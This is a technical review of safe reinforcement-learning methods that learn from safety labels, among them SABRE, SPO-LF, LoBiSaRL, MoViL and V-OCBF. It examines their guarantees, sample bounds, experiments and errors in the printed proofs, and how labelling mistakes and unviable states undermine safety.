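The proof compares the best safe policy with a cautious copy of it. The copy takes the same actions in every settled state and follows $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ in the others, so it is a permitted policy. The two policies can earn different rewards only in episodes that reach an unsettled state, which happens with probability at most $U(\mathcal{D})$. In such an episode the copy earns at most $H$ less, because each step earns at most 1. The best permitted policy therefore falls short of the best safe policy by at most $H\,U(\mathcal{D})$.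 If an episode has 100 steps and no safe policy has more than one chance in 10,000 of reaching an unsettled state, the shortfall is at most 0.01.

### Why chasing reward gives no bound

The lemma suggests a simple method. The agent pursues the real reward, switches to $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ whenever it reaches an unsettled state, and asks about that state after the episode. This method is just as safe as SABRE, but Bennett and colleagues could not prove how quickly it learns.

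Imagine a robot that earns a steady reward in the living room. A metal door sill leads to a much dirtier bedroom, and the labels so far don't settle whether the robot can safely cross it. The robot may drive up to the sill and stop, but it earns nothing by doing so. Once it has found a good route around the living room, it may therefore never go to the sill and ask for a label. $U(\mathcal{D})$ then stays high, because the best safe policy crosses the sill. The robot might come across the sill while trying out different routes, but nothing limits how long that would take.

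The number of labels is also hard to bound. CAL, the active-learning rule that requests labels only in the region of disagreement, has good bounds when all cases come from one fixed source. But an agent that keeps improving its policy changes the source, because each new policy visits different states.

### The two loops

SABRE separates learning about safety from earning reward. It has an outer loop of $N$ rounds, each containing $B$ passes through an inner loop:

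1. At the start of a round, SABRE fixes the set of permitted policies using all the labels so far.
2. It ignores the real reward and gives the agent a reward of 1 for each visit to an unsettled state. The black-box algorithm finds a permitted policy that collects as much of this reward as possible.
3. The agent follows that policy for $m$ episodes and records the states it visits.
4. The oracle labels each action that the candidates still disagree about in those states.
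5. SABRE repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has made $B$ passes, then starts a new round with a larger permitted set.

After the last round, the black-box algorithm optimises the real reward over the policies that the labels now permit.

In the house, the robot would drive to the door sill because the owner hasn't settled whether it may cross. It would stop there, record what it sees, and ask the owner after the episode whether "forward" is safe there. If the owner answers "safe", the next round can include policies that enter the bedroom.

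Keeping the permitted set fixed during a round helps with the proof because each pass then collects its labels using one unchanging policy, and known results for learning from a fixed source apply. With enough episodes, one pass very probably halves the share of steps that this policy spends in unsettled states, unless that share is already negligible.

However, reducing the share for one policy may not reduce it for another. Bennett and colleagues therefore assume that a limited number of policies can cover the whole environment. The policy-cover dimension $d_\Pi$ is the smallest number such that, from any set of safe policies, one can choose $d_\Pi$ whose combined visits to any group of states at least equal those of any single policy in the set. With $S$ separate states, $d_\Pi$ is at most $S$, because one can choose, for each state, the policy that visits it most.

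We can limit the number of passes by adding up the visits to unsettled states. Suppose $d_\Pi$ is 21 and the permitted policy most exposed to unsettled states spends 8 per cent of its steps in them. The shares for the 21 covering policies then add up to at most $21\times 8=168$ percentage points. As long as the worst share stays above half its starting value, each pass removes at least one point from that total. After 168 passes nothing would be left, so the worst share must have halved by then. Repeating this halving until the worst share reaches a target $\Delta$ takes SABRE at most $8\,d_\Pi\lceil\log_2(1/\Delta)\rceil$ passes per round.

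### Why H rounds are enough

If the candidates are varied enough, the robot may start with no certified action except staying put. It can still record the view from its charging dock, and the owner can label every possible first move. The policy doesn't affect where an episode starts, so the first round of labels settles which first moves are safe in nearly all starting states, whatever policy the robot follows.

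In the second round, the robot can take any first move that is safe in those states. It can then reach nearly every state that a safe policy could reach at step two, and the owner can label the moves from there. Each further round extends this by one step. After $H$ rounds, the labels cover nearly every state that a safe policy could reach in an episode of $H$ steps. Labels on one state often determine the labels on others, so fewer rounds may be enough in practice.

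The formal proof quantifies "nearly". After $n$ rounds, the chance that a safe policy reaches an unsettled state in its first $n$ steps is at most $n/H$ times a small target, which Bennett and colleagues set at $\varepsilon/(2H)$. By Lemma 1, incomplete knowledge then adds at most $\varepsilon/2$ of error, which leaves $\varepsilon/2$ for errors in the final optimisation.

The printed proof has a small error here. It compares the best safe policy with a copy based on the labels at the end of the round, but the permitted set depends on the labels at the start. Using the earlier labels fixes the proof and leaves the bound unchanged.

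### How many episodes and labels

Theorem 2 states that SABRE, run for $N=H$ rounds with large enough $B$ and $m$, returns a safe policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this policy's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's. The numbers of episodes and labels are at most

$$n_{\text{episodes}}=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^4}{\varepsilon}\log\frac1\delta\; d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{VC}+H\,d_\Pi\; n_{\text{Alg}}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{H^2},\delta\right)\right),$$

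$$n_{\text{labels}}=\tilde O\!\left(A\,H^2\log\frac1\varepsilon\,\log\frac1\delta\; d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{VC}\right).$$

The bound on labels can fail with a further probability of at most $\delta$. The notation $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and some logarithms.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $H$, $A$ | Steps in an episode; actions to choose from |
| $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ | Permitted shortfall in reward; permitted chance of missing that target |
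| $d_{VC}$ | VC dimension: the largest number of pairs that the candidates can label in every possible combination of safe and unsafe |
| $d_\theta$ | Upper limit on the disagreement coefficient at every step of every safe policy |
| $d_\Pi$ | Policy-cover dimension |
| $n_{\text{Alg}}(\varepsilon,\delta)$ | Episodes the black-box algorithm needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted policy with probability $1-\delta$ |

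The VC dimension measures how flexible the set of candidates is. For the unknown speed limit it is 1, because a limit can make any one speed safe or unsafe, but it can't make a slower speed unsafe and a faster one safe. A finite set of candidates $\mathcal{F}$ has a VC dimension of at most $\log_2|\mathcal{F}|$.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) describes the disagreement coefficient as perhaps the most studied measure of difficulty in the field. SABRE's bound includes the square of this coefficient. The coefficient was 2 for the speed limit and at least 100 for the trailer that sways in one narrow band of speeds, so its square would contribute a factor of 4 to the bound for the speed limit and at least 10,000 for the trailer.

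When cases come from a single source and labels contain no errors, Hanneke's *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) bounds the number of labels needed by roughly the disagreement coefficient times the VC dimension times $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. SABRE's bound has the same logarithm, with additional factors for the number of actions, the episode length and the variety of policies that the labels have to cover.

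The bound on labels grows much more slowly than the bound on episodes. The next table compares the parts of the two bounds that depend on $H$ and $\varepsilon$, using base-10 logarithms. The figures show how fast the bounds grow, not actual numbers of labels or episodes.

| $H$ | $\varepsilon$ | $H^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$, for labels | $H^4/\varepsilon$, for episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 25 | 6,250 |
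| 5 | 0.01 | 50 | 62,500 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 200 | 1,000,000 |

Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the factor for labels and multiplies the factor for episodes by ten. The full bound on labels could grow up to about fourfold, because the derivation in the appendix contains a second factor, $\log m$, that also grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The number of episodes may also grow more than tenfold, depending on the black-box algorithm.

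The simplest environment in the paper has $S$ separate states and no other structure. With an algorithm called UCB-VI as the black box, the bound on episodes is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^8 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log^4\!\frac1\delta\; d_\theta^2\, d_{VC}\right).$$

Here the tenfold reduction in $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of episodes by a hundred. In their 2022 preprint, Bennett and colleagues gave this bound with $S^4$ instead of $S^2$. For 100 states, the published bound is 10,000 times smaller. The published version's bound for UCB-VI applies only when the number of episodes is at least $S^3A$, which is four million for 100 states and four actions. The algorithm and main theorem are the same in both versions.

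### The experiment

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small artificial environment with four actions and five steps per episode. The environment has 21 underlying states, but the agent sees only noisy observations of them. The agent also receives a list of safety features for each action, and the true safety function is linear in those features.

The environment contains four paths. One gives high rewards but reveals the safety function slowly, and another gives negative rewards but reveals it quickly. A third is safe but earns nothing, and the agent can always switch to it. Unsafe actions lead to the fourth. The highest possible return is 2.8, which the agent earns by staying on the high-reward path.

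SABRE ran for 7,000 episodes in each of five replications. It spent the first 5,500 episodes exploring to learn what was safe, the next 1,000 optimising reward, and the last 500 following the finished policy. It took no unsafe action and reached a near-optimal return. A learner with no safety constraint reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions.

SABRE requested labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered. That is about 70 labels if each step counts as one pair, or about 280 if it counts as four, one for each action.

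The researchers built the environment to satisfy the method's assumptions about safety. A program gave perfect labels, the candidate functions included the true one, and a safe action was always available. The result shows that SABRE works when these assumptions hold, but it is little evidence of how well SABRE would work with human labellers.

The near-optimal return does not follow from Theorem 2 either. Bennett and colleagues used PPO as the black box, which works well in practice but lacks the guarantee the theorem needs. They also made only one inner pass per round, whereas the formula above gives 2,184 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ with $d_\Pi$ at its upper limit of 21. The theoretical bounds are far too pessimistic to use for planning. For this type of environment and the algorithm analysed in the paper, the bound on episodes is about $4\times10^{22}$, even with all constants, logarithms and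 remaining factors set to 1.

Using PPO doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because every action has to pass the same check, whichever algorithm proposes it. If PPO fails to find a route to some unsettled states, the agent learns less and its final policy is more cautious.

The published paper also compares SABRE with the simple method that pursues reward, which was equally safe and "almost as competitive" overall. SABRE did better in one comparison, reaching a return of 1.9 with only about 70 labels, the fewest of the settings tested. Bennett and colleagues call the simple method a strong baseline and leave open whether it has a comparable guarantee or any failure cases. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for exploring safety separately, even in an environment designed to favor it.

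### When a label is wrong

Some assumptions affect reward and effort but not safety. For example, if the disagreement coefficient or the policy-cover dimension is very large, the agent stays safe but may need too many labels to be useful. But a wrong label can remove the safety guarantee altogether.

If the car's true speed limit is 0.5 but the labeller mistakenly marks 0.8 as safe, SABRE eliminates every candidate limit below 0.8, including the true one. It then certifies all speeds up to 0.8. It never requests a label for 0.6, because all the remaining candidates classify that speed as safe.

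A false "unsafe" label can also lead to danger. Suppose the trailer sways at speeds between 0.60 and 0.61, and each candidate has exactly one unsafe band, at most 0.02 wide. If the labeller wrongly marks 0.20 as unsafe, every surviving candidate has a band that contains 0.20. SABRE then certifies all speeds above 0.22 as safe, including those at which the trailer sways.

The mistake will not show up as a contradiction between labels. SABRE requests a label only when the surviving candidates disagree, so at least one candidate fits either answer. If the program updates the candidates after each label, as it did in the experiment, at least one will always remain, however many labels are wrong.

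Even a low error rate is therefore a serious problem. If each of 70 labels has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all are correct is only about 50 per cent. At the 14 per cent error rate estimated from the button-pressing study, the chance is about one in 40,000. Asking each question 15 times and taking the majority answer would raise that chance to about 97 per cent, but would require 1,050 labels.

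Some active-learning methods tolerate noise. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes one of the first, A², which Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford developed for almost any type of classifier and any pattern of errors. Such methods drop a candidate only when the evidence against it is strong enough, rather than at the first mismatch, but they lose much of active learning's saving in labels. According to *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), the number of labels must in the worst case include a term proportional to the number of cases times the error rate of the best candidate. With 10,000 cases and a 14 per cent error rate, that term is 1,400.

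*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) applies a similar idea to safety. The learner receives noisy feedback, which can be a yes or no, and keeps every candidate safety rule whose predictions stay within a statistical margin of its running estimates. It takes only actions that all of these rules classify as safe. One wrong label no longer rules out the correct rule, but the safety guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

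The learner gets feedback only on the actions it takes, so it may have to give up reward to gain information. Sridharan and Yoo prove that in some problems this tradeoff prevents any safe learner from approaching the best safe reward. Their setting is simpler than SABRE's in that the learner's current action doesn't move it to a new state with different options, so their result doesn't directly give a noise-tolerant version of SABRE.

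Another way to contain errors is to certify with separate labels, as Haroon and Fleming do. When they flipped the preference labels behind their ranking of recordings, the ranking got worse but the certificate remained valid. SABRE uses the same labels for learning and certification, so a labeling error affects both.

### When the true safety function is missing

The guarantee also fails if the designer's candidates don't include the true function. In the stairs example, two correct labels were enough to certify moving at 0.3 metres a second when two metres from the edge. If a cord lies there, no linear function of speed and distance to the stairs can represent the hazard. Because the candidates all agree, SABRE would certify the move without asking for a label, and the robot would run over the cord.

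Bennett and colleagues call this a major limitation. A designer can reduce the risk by including more candidates, but then each label settles fewer cases. If the candidates can fit any combination of labels, the agent can never certify a state that nobody has labelled. To avoid this, Bennett and colleagues suggest assuming a minimum gap between the scores of safe and unsafe pairs, though this assumption might also be false.

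SABRE's theorem needs only a finite VC dimension, so it allows more than linear scores, although Wachi and colleagues' comparison of methods lists SABRE as requiring a generalised linear model. Checking the candidates is the harder part. For neural networks, Bennett and colleagues suggest using the range of an ensemble's predictions, but warn that the safety guarantee may then no longer hold.

More candidates can't help if the observation itself leaves out the hazard, as when a rug hides a cord from the camera.

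### When no policy is known to be safe

Without $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, the agent may have no action certified as safe, even at the first step. A designer can supply some labels in advance, but the agent may still reach a state those labels don't cover. A vacuum cleaner can stay put in such a state, but Wachi and colleagues argue that a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, one metre from a wall, has no safe action left.

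An agent needs some outside knowledge to learn the boundary safely. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell beforehand which is which. No learning rule can guarantee a good result, because the agent can only find out by trying an action, which risks a permanent mistake. In SABRE, the oracle provides the missing information by labelling actions that the agent hasn't tried.

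Plaut and colleagues do not require a known safe policy, and their agent is never reset. At any step, the agent can ask a mentor to demonstrate what to do. It acts alone only when its current state is close enough to one in which the mentor demonstrated the same action. This assumes that an action that is right in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. Under further standard assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

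Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent must either ask the mentor for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can avoid both only if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, much as SABRE needs a limited set of safety functions.

The mentor has to be available while the agent is acting, a requirement SABRE was designed to avoid, and the agent's need for help can decline slowly. If a state consists of $n$ numbers, the bound on requests over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 requests when $n$ is 1 and about 530,000 when $n$ is 10.

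## Does a safe action now leave a safe action later?

SABRE needs a policy that is safe in every state, but some states have no safe action left. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour one metre from a wall. The driver made the crash unavoidable earlier, while the road ahead was still clear.

### Viable states and traps

If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 48 metres to stop from that speed. Suppose the wall blocks the whole road and the car is 40 metres away. The car can no longer avoid the wall, but it won't hit anything in the next tenth of a second, whatever the driver does, so a person who judges only the present step would label every action safe.

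A state is viable if some sequence of safe actions remains available from it. A state can be safe without being viable. In a simplified example, a car's speed is the number of squares it moves per step, and it can slow down by at most one square per step. If it brakes from a speed of 4, it moves three squares, then two, then one, so it needs six free squares to stop. If it has fewer than six, its state may be safe now, but it can't avoid a crash.

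| Free squares ahead at speed 4 | Safe moves left, braking hard | Viable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | No |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | No |
| 5 | 2 | No |
| 6 or more | No limit | Yes |

If the car has five free squares ahead, its first two moves are harmless and the third hits the wall. A labeller who judges one step at a time would correctly label "brake" as safe in this state, and a safety classifier trained on her labels would let the car enter that state.

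A vacuum cleaner rarely has this problem because it can stop almost anywhere. Viability matters more for machines that coast, fall or fly. A designer could ask labellers whether the car can still avoid a crash, but the labellers would have to know its braking distance. The methods below use a program to calculate this instead.

### Checking for a way back

SPO-LF, the algorithm in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021), avoids traps by checking that the agent can get back. It assumes that the agent knows exactly which state each action leads to. Each state has a hidden safety value between 0 and 1, and the agent must avoid states whose value is below a threshold. The agent gets a noisy reading of the value in its current state, and its sensors show the features of nearby states. It fits a model to the readings and uses it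 to predict the safety of states it hasn't visited from their features.

The readings are numbers, but a yes-or-no label can serve as a very noisy reading of the safety value if that value is the probability of a "safe" label.

SPO-LF lets the agent enter a new state only if the state passes three checks:

1. A cautious estimate of its safety value is above the threshold.
2. The agent can reach it through states that it has already accepted.
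3. From there, the agent can return to the accepted states without passing through any state that fails the first check.

The simplified car would never reach speed 4 with five free squares, because no route leads back from there. But the check is stricter than viability. If a robot can drive down a step into a safe room but can't climb back out, SPO-LF would not let it enter, even though the room is viable.

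The algorithm normally pursues reward. If its target state hasn't passed the checks, it first visits the accepted states where its predictions are least certain, to improve its model. Without this rule, the agent often got stuck in a state with little reward, like the robot that never goes to the door sill.

In a test on 25 by 25 grids, SPO-LF took no unsafe actions. A similar learner without the safety constraint took 3.4 on average, and an agent that moved at random took 49. SPO-LF also took no unsafe actions in 200 runs of a navigation task from Safety Gym, while three constrained deep-learning methods all took some. The agents received 10 safety readings in advance for the grid and 40 for the navigation task. The researchers had to divide the floor into a 50 by 50 grid to run SPO-LF on the navigation task, and they describe the method as far from practical for continuous states and actions.

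Wachi, Wei and Sui say they assume known transitions for simplicity, and that handling unknown ones would not be difficult. Random transitions are a bigger obstacle because if a wheel can slip, for example, the agent may not be able to follow its planned way back.

### How LoBiSaRL looks ahead

LoBiSaRL, an algorithm that Wachi and colleagues published in 2024, handles state transitions that are unknown and random. It learns from yes-or-no labels on the actions the agent takes. It applies the whole-episode requirement at every step $t$, so the agent must take only safe actions from $t$ through the last step $T$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

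As before, the logistic function $\mu$ turns a hidden score $g(s,a)$, a weighted sum of $m$ known features, into the probability that the pair is safe. The agent estimates the weights from the labels and allows for error. If $\hat g$ is the estimated score and $\phi$ the vector of features, then with probability at least $1-\Delta$,

$$|g(s,a)-\hat g(s,a)|\le \beta\sqrt{\phi^{\top}W^{-1}\phi},\qquad \beta=\frac{3\sigma}{\xi}\sqrt{\ln\frac{3}{\Delta}} .$$

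The matrix $W$ measures how well the labels cover different combinations of features. If $n$ labels are for pairs with the same features, the square root is $1/\sqrt n$ for those pairs, so quadrupling the number of labels halves the margin of error. If all the labels come from slow driving, the margin for fast driving stays wide. The constant $\sigma$ measures the noise in the labels, and $\xi$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over a range of plausible scores. Subtracting the margin from the estimate gives $\ell(s,a)$, a lower bound on the score.

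The 2021 paper's version of this bound requires the labels to cover every direction of feature space well enough. LoBiSaRL's lemma omits this condition, although both papers take the bound from the same earlier work. The omission matters because LoBiSaRL's own test started with ten labels. For yes-or-no labels and the logistic function, with $\Delta$ at 5 per cent, the condition requires more than 3,000, even if there is only one feature.

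LoBiSaRL predicts safety at later steps using a conservative policy, which changes the state only a little at each step. For a car, Wachi and colleagues suggest driving at a low constant speed. They assume that the further the agent's action is from the conservative one, the further the state can move, and that similar state-action pairs have similar features. Together, these assumptions limit how much the score can fall at each step.

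Let $x_t$ be an upper limit on the distance between the agent's action at step $t$ and the conservative action. Between now and the end of the episode, the score can fall by at most

$$L_1\Big[L_2(T-t)+(L_3-1)\,x_t+L_3\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T-1}x_\tau+x_T\Big].$$

The constants $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ depend on how quickly features and states can change. The $L_2$ term accounts for drift that occurs even under the conservative policy. The other terms account for the effect of departing from that policy, now and later.

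The agent may depart from the conservative policy now if it would still be safe to follow that policy for the rest of the episode. The permitted actions are therefore

$$A_t=\big\{a:\ \ell(s_t,a)-L_1\big[L_2(T-t)+(L_3-1)\,x_t\big]\ge z\big\},$$

where $z$ is the lowest acceptable score.

Suppose, with invented figures, that $L_1=1$, $L_2=0.02$, $L_3=3$ and $z=8.5$, and that the lower bound on the score is 10. With 49 steps to go, drift could use up 0.98 of the 1.5 margin between $z$ and the bound. That leaves 0.52, so the agent may depart from the conservative action by 0.26. With ten steps to go, drift could use up only 0.2, and the agent may depart by 0.65. The agent has more freedom near the end of an episode because less drift can accumulate in the remaining steps.

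A Lagrange multiplier penalises departures while the agent optimises its reward. If the resulting policy still proposes an action outside $A_t$, the agent takes the nearest permitted action. The algorithm as printed doesn't specify what to do at a step where no action is permitted. Following the conservative policy would be the natural choice.

Early in training, when there are few labels, the agent can use a different lower bound, which is the conservative action's score at the start of the episode minus the most that score could have fallen since. This bound needs no labels, but someone has to supply the starting score.

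LoBiSaRL makes a weaker assumption than SABRE, which needs a policy that is safe everywhere. LoBiSaRL's conservative policy only has to change the state slowly, provided the agent starts far enough inside the safe region. This assumption doesn't fit the speeding car well, because at 100 kilometres an hour a car moves nearly three metres in a tenth of a second whatever the driver does. If the designer wants to include such speeds, $L_2$ has to allow for that movement, and over 50 steps the drift could easily rule out every action.

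### The grid test

Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 randomly generated 20 by 20 grids, with 50 steps per episode. The agent chose one of four directions and moved as intended 80 per cent of the time. The table gives average results, with reward shown relative to that of an agent that ignored safety.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
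| Uses a linear safety model | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Checks only the present step | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

The last two rows show that looking ahead eliminated the remaining 3.3 unsafe actions but reduced the reward by about 12 per cent. The agent that checked only the present step presumably acted unsafely when a random move took it to an unintended state.

Finding no unsafe actions in 100 grids is a good result, but up to about 3 per cent of grids could still produce at least one. The researchers also generated the safety function to fit LoBiSaRL's model and used a program to supply the labels, so the test doesn't cover cases where the features leave out a hazard or people supply the labels.

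### What the guarantee amounts to

If each step is safe with probability 0.999, all 50 steps are safe with probability $0.999^{50}$, or about 0.951.

Theorem 1 of the LoBiSaRL paper should express this multiplication, but the printed formula appears to be wrong. It gives

$$\delta=1-(1-\mu(z))^{T-t}.$$

By the paper's own definitions, $\mu(z)$ is the lowest permitted probability that a step is safe, so $1-\mu(z)$ is the probability that it is unsafe. With $\mu(z)$ at 0.999, the printed formula would put the chance of a safe episode at $0.001^{49}$, which is practically zero. The proof in the appendix contains the same expression, as do the poster and slides that Wachi and colleagues prepared for the AAAI conference. The exponent is also one too small, because there are $T-t+1$ steps from $t$ to $T$. The formula that follows from the definitions is

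$$\delta=1-\mu(z)^{\,T-t+1}.$$

This looks like a notation error. It doesn't affect how the algorithm chooses actions, but a designer who used the printed formula to choose $z$ would get a useless value.

The corrected formula makes it possible to work out what a strong guarantee would require, which the paper doesn't do. For a 99 per cent chance of 50 safe steps, each step must be safe with probability of about 0.9998. The score that corresponds to this is

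$$z=\ln\frac{0.9998}{0.0002}\approx 8.5 .$$

The paper assumes that the feature vector has a length of at most 1 and the weight vector a length of at most $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of features, so no score can exceed $\sqrt m$. A score of 8.5 therefore needs at least 73 features. With 73 features, the highest possible score is about 8.54, which leaves almost no margin for drift or estimation error.

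High scores also make the estimation error much larger. The logistic function is nearly flat there, so the constant $\xi$ is tiny, and pairs with scores of 8 and 9 would both be labelled "safe" almost every time. If the weight vector has length 8.5, the range the paper uses extends to scores of 9.5, where the slope is about 0.000075. With the usual noise constant for yes-or-no outcomes, $\sigma=1/2$, and $\Delta$ at 5 per cent, $\beta$ is about 40,000. Reducing the margin of error to one unit of score would take about 1.6 billion labels, even if they all concerned pairs with the same features. The bound based on drift needs no labels, but it only helps if someone already knows that the episode starts with a high enough score.

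Human error adds to the difficulty because the model treats every wrong "unsafe" label as evidence of real danger. At the 14 per cent error rate estimated from the button-pressing study, a perfectly safe action would get a "safe" label only 86 per cent of the time. The model would then put the chance that fifty such actions in a row are all safe at $0.86^{50}$, or about one in 1,900. The designer would have to clean up the labels first.

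The grid result is thus much better than the theorem guarantees. LoBiSaRL's rule for looking ahead seems useful, but its guarantee is too weak for a designer to rely on over long episodes.

### Learning which actions lead to a violation

Other methods use records that mark each step with a 1 if the agent violated the safety rule and a 0 if it didn't. The program uses these records to train a safety critic, which estimates whether an action will lead to a violation later.

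*Recovery RL* (2020) uses the recursion

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is the recorded 1 or 0. If the agent is already violating the rule, the value is 1. If not, the value is the average of the next step's values, reduced by the discount factor $\gamma$. Danger therefore spreads backwards through the records, from a crash to the step before it and then to the step before that. In *Recovery RL*, the critic determines when a separate recovery policy takes over from the ordinary one. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) uses a similar critic to restrict the agent's actions while it learns new tasks.

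Discounting can make a filter miss distant danger. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, an action that leads to a certain crash 22 steps ahead has a value of about 0.098, so a filter that blocks actions with values above 0.1 would allow it. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the value is about 0.80, and the filter would block the action.

A critic also has to learn from violations, and it is least accurate early in training. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) addresses this by training the critic to overestimate risk, and proves a bound on the probability of failure throughout training. According to the paper, failures still occur, and the theory can't precisely account for the network's errors at that early stage.

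These critics estimate what will happen if the agent continues with its current policy, which is different from viability. A reckless driver may be about to crash although braking would still prevent it. To find out whether any policy can avoid a violation, the program has to assume the best next action. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) does this without a discount, for environments in which each action has one definite result $s'$:

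$$b(s,a)=i(s)+(1-i(s))\,\min_{a'}b(s',a').$$

Here $i(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is unsafe. A state-action pair has value 1 if $s$ is already unsafe or if every possible continuation leads to an unsafe state.

This equation has more than one solution. If $b$ is 1 everywhere, both sides equal 1, so a critic that classifies every action as unsafe satisfies the equation. A discount would remove this solution, but would again give distant danger less weight.

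### Removing doomed states round by round

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both problems by counting steps. Their method, MoViL, starts with the set $\mathcal K_0$ of all states that are not themselves violations. It then repeatedly removes the states from which no action is certain to stay in the set:

$$\mathcal K_{k+1}=\{s\in\mathcal K_k:\ \text{some action leads to }\mathcal K_k\text{ with certainty}\}.$$

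After $k$ rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay safe for at least $k$ more steps. For the simplified car at speed 4, the first round removes the states with up to two free squares, the second those with three or four, and the third the state with five. Later rounds remove no states at that speed. Each round only removes states, and never a viable one, so the process can end with every state classified as unsafe only if none is viable. Wang and Zhang prove that, under standard conditions, the sets shrink to exactly the viable states.

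MoViL learns these sets from recordings and never acts during training. In each round, it marks a recorded step as a success if there was no violation and the next state was kept in the previous round. A network then learns how often steps from each state succeed. One good action is enough to make a state viable, even if most recorded actions were bad, so MoViL keeps a state if the network predicts that at least a tenth of its recorded steps succeed. It also keeps any state from which a recording shows $k$ safe steps in a row.

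These rules make sense if every action has one definite result, but they can fail when results are random. Suppose a tenth of the recorded actions in one state always work, while in another state every action works only a tenth of the time. Both states have the same success rate, so MoViL could keep both, although only the first is viable. Likewise, $k$ safe steps on a slippery floor may have been luck. The theorem about learning from recordings therefore assumes that nothing is random. It also assumes a limit on the network's error in every state kept in the previous round, and nobody can check that limit in practice.

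Wang and Zhang first tested MoViL on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. They calculated the viable states separately and compared them with the learned set. FISOR and FVI are earlier methods, and FVI has the advantage of using a model of how the car moves.

| Method | Overlap with the true set | Trapped states classified as viable | Viable states classified as trapped |
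|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% |
| FVI | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% |
| FISOR | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.52% |

MoViL had the highest overlap and trained about 65 times as fast as FVI. But misclassifying a trapped state as viable is the more dangerous mistake, and FISOR made no such errors at this precision. A designer who cared only about avoiding crashes might reasonably prefer FISOR, even though it misclassified about one viable state in 18.

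Wang and Zhang then used the learned sets to check the actions of a policy trained to imitate good recordings. MoViL stayed within the average-cost limit on all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, as did one of the six competing methods, GSCO. MoViL's average cost was 4 per cent of the limit on the robot tasks and 3 per cent on the driving tasks, compared with 7 and 15 per cent for GSCO. MoViL also earned more reward on average.

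The stated aim, however, was no violations, and the reported cost was above zero on 12 of the 17 tasks. The fallback may be one reason. When the check rejects an action, the agent compares it with nine random variations and takes whichever has the lowest predicted cost, even if it also fails the check.

### When a number is available

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, use a similar recursion but start from a number instead of a yes or no. Their method learns a barrier function $B$, which is positive in states where the agent can stay safe and negative elsewhere. The present safety margin $\ell$ could be the distance to an obstacle. The barrier satisfies

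$$B(s_t)=\min\Big\{\ell(s_t),\ \max_{a}B(s_{t+1})\Big\}.$$

A state's value is therefore the smaller of its present margin and the value of its best continuation. If the margin were $+1$ for safe states and $-1$ for unsafe ones, this would be the same as the yes-or-no recursion.

Tayal and colleagues ran experiments on speed-limit tasks that came with a 0/1 cost for driving too fast. They replaced this cost with the difference between the limit and the current speed because they wanted a signal that changes continuously as the agent approaches the limit.

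This recursion also has useless solutions, such as a constant negative barrier, so the method uses a discount. It learns only from recorded actions and gives more weight to those with the best outcomes. When the agent acts, a filter changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the barrier from falling too fast. To do this, it uses a learned model of how the vehicle moves.

With the filter, 98.3 per cent of episodes on an obstacle-avoidance task were safe, compared with 95.8 per cent for FISOR and 48.9 per cent for the imitation policy without a filter. When the filter used the vehicle's true equations of motion instead of the learned model, the figure rose to 99.5 per cent, so errors in the learned model probably caused most of the remaining collisions. When the researchers also used the learned model to train the barrier, 94.6 per cent of episodes were safe. They acknowledge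 that the learned barrier's guarantees are empirical, not formally verified.

### Whose labels?

None of the experiments with SPO-LF, LoBiSaRL, MoViL or V-OCBF used human labels. The safety information came from simulators or from formulas for distance and speed. Real machines can collect some of this information automatically, since a bumper can detect a collision and a speedometer can detect speeding. People are needed for hazards that no sensor detects, such as a machine running over its owner's belongings.

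The recursions could suit human labellers, because a person only has to recognise a violation once it has happened. The program then computes which earlier states made it unavoidable.

However, labelling errors would spread. If a labeller misses a hazard, the program may also keep the states that lead to it. A false "unsafe" label can instead cause the program to remove safe states. Wang and Zhang point out that once MoViL wrongly removes a state, it can't restore that state and may go on to remove others that depend on it.

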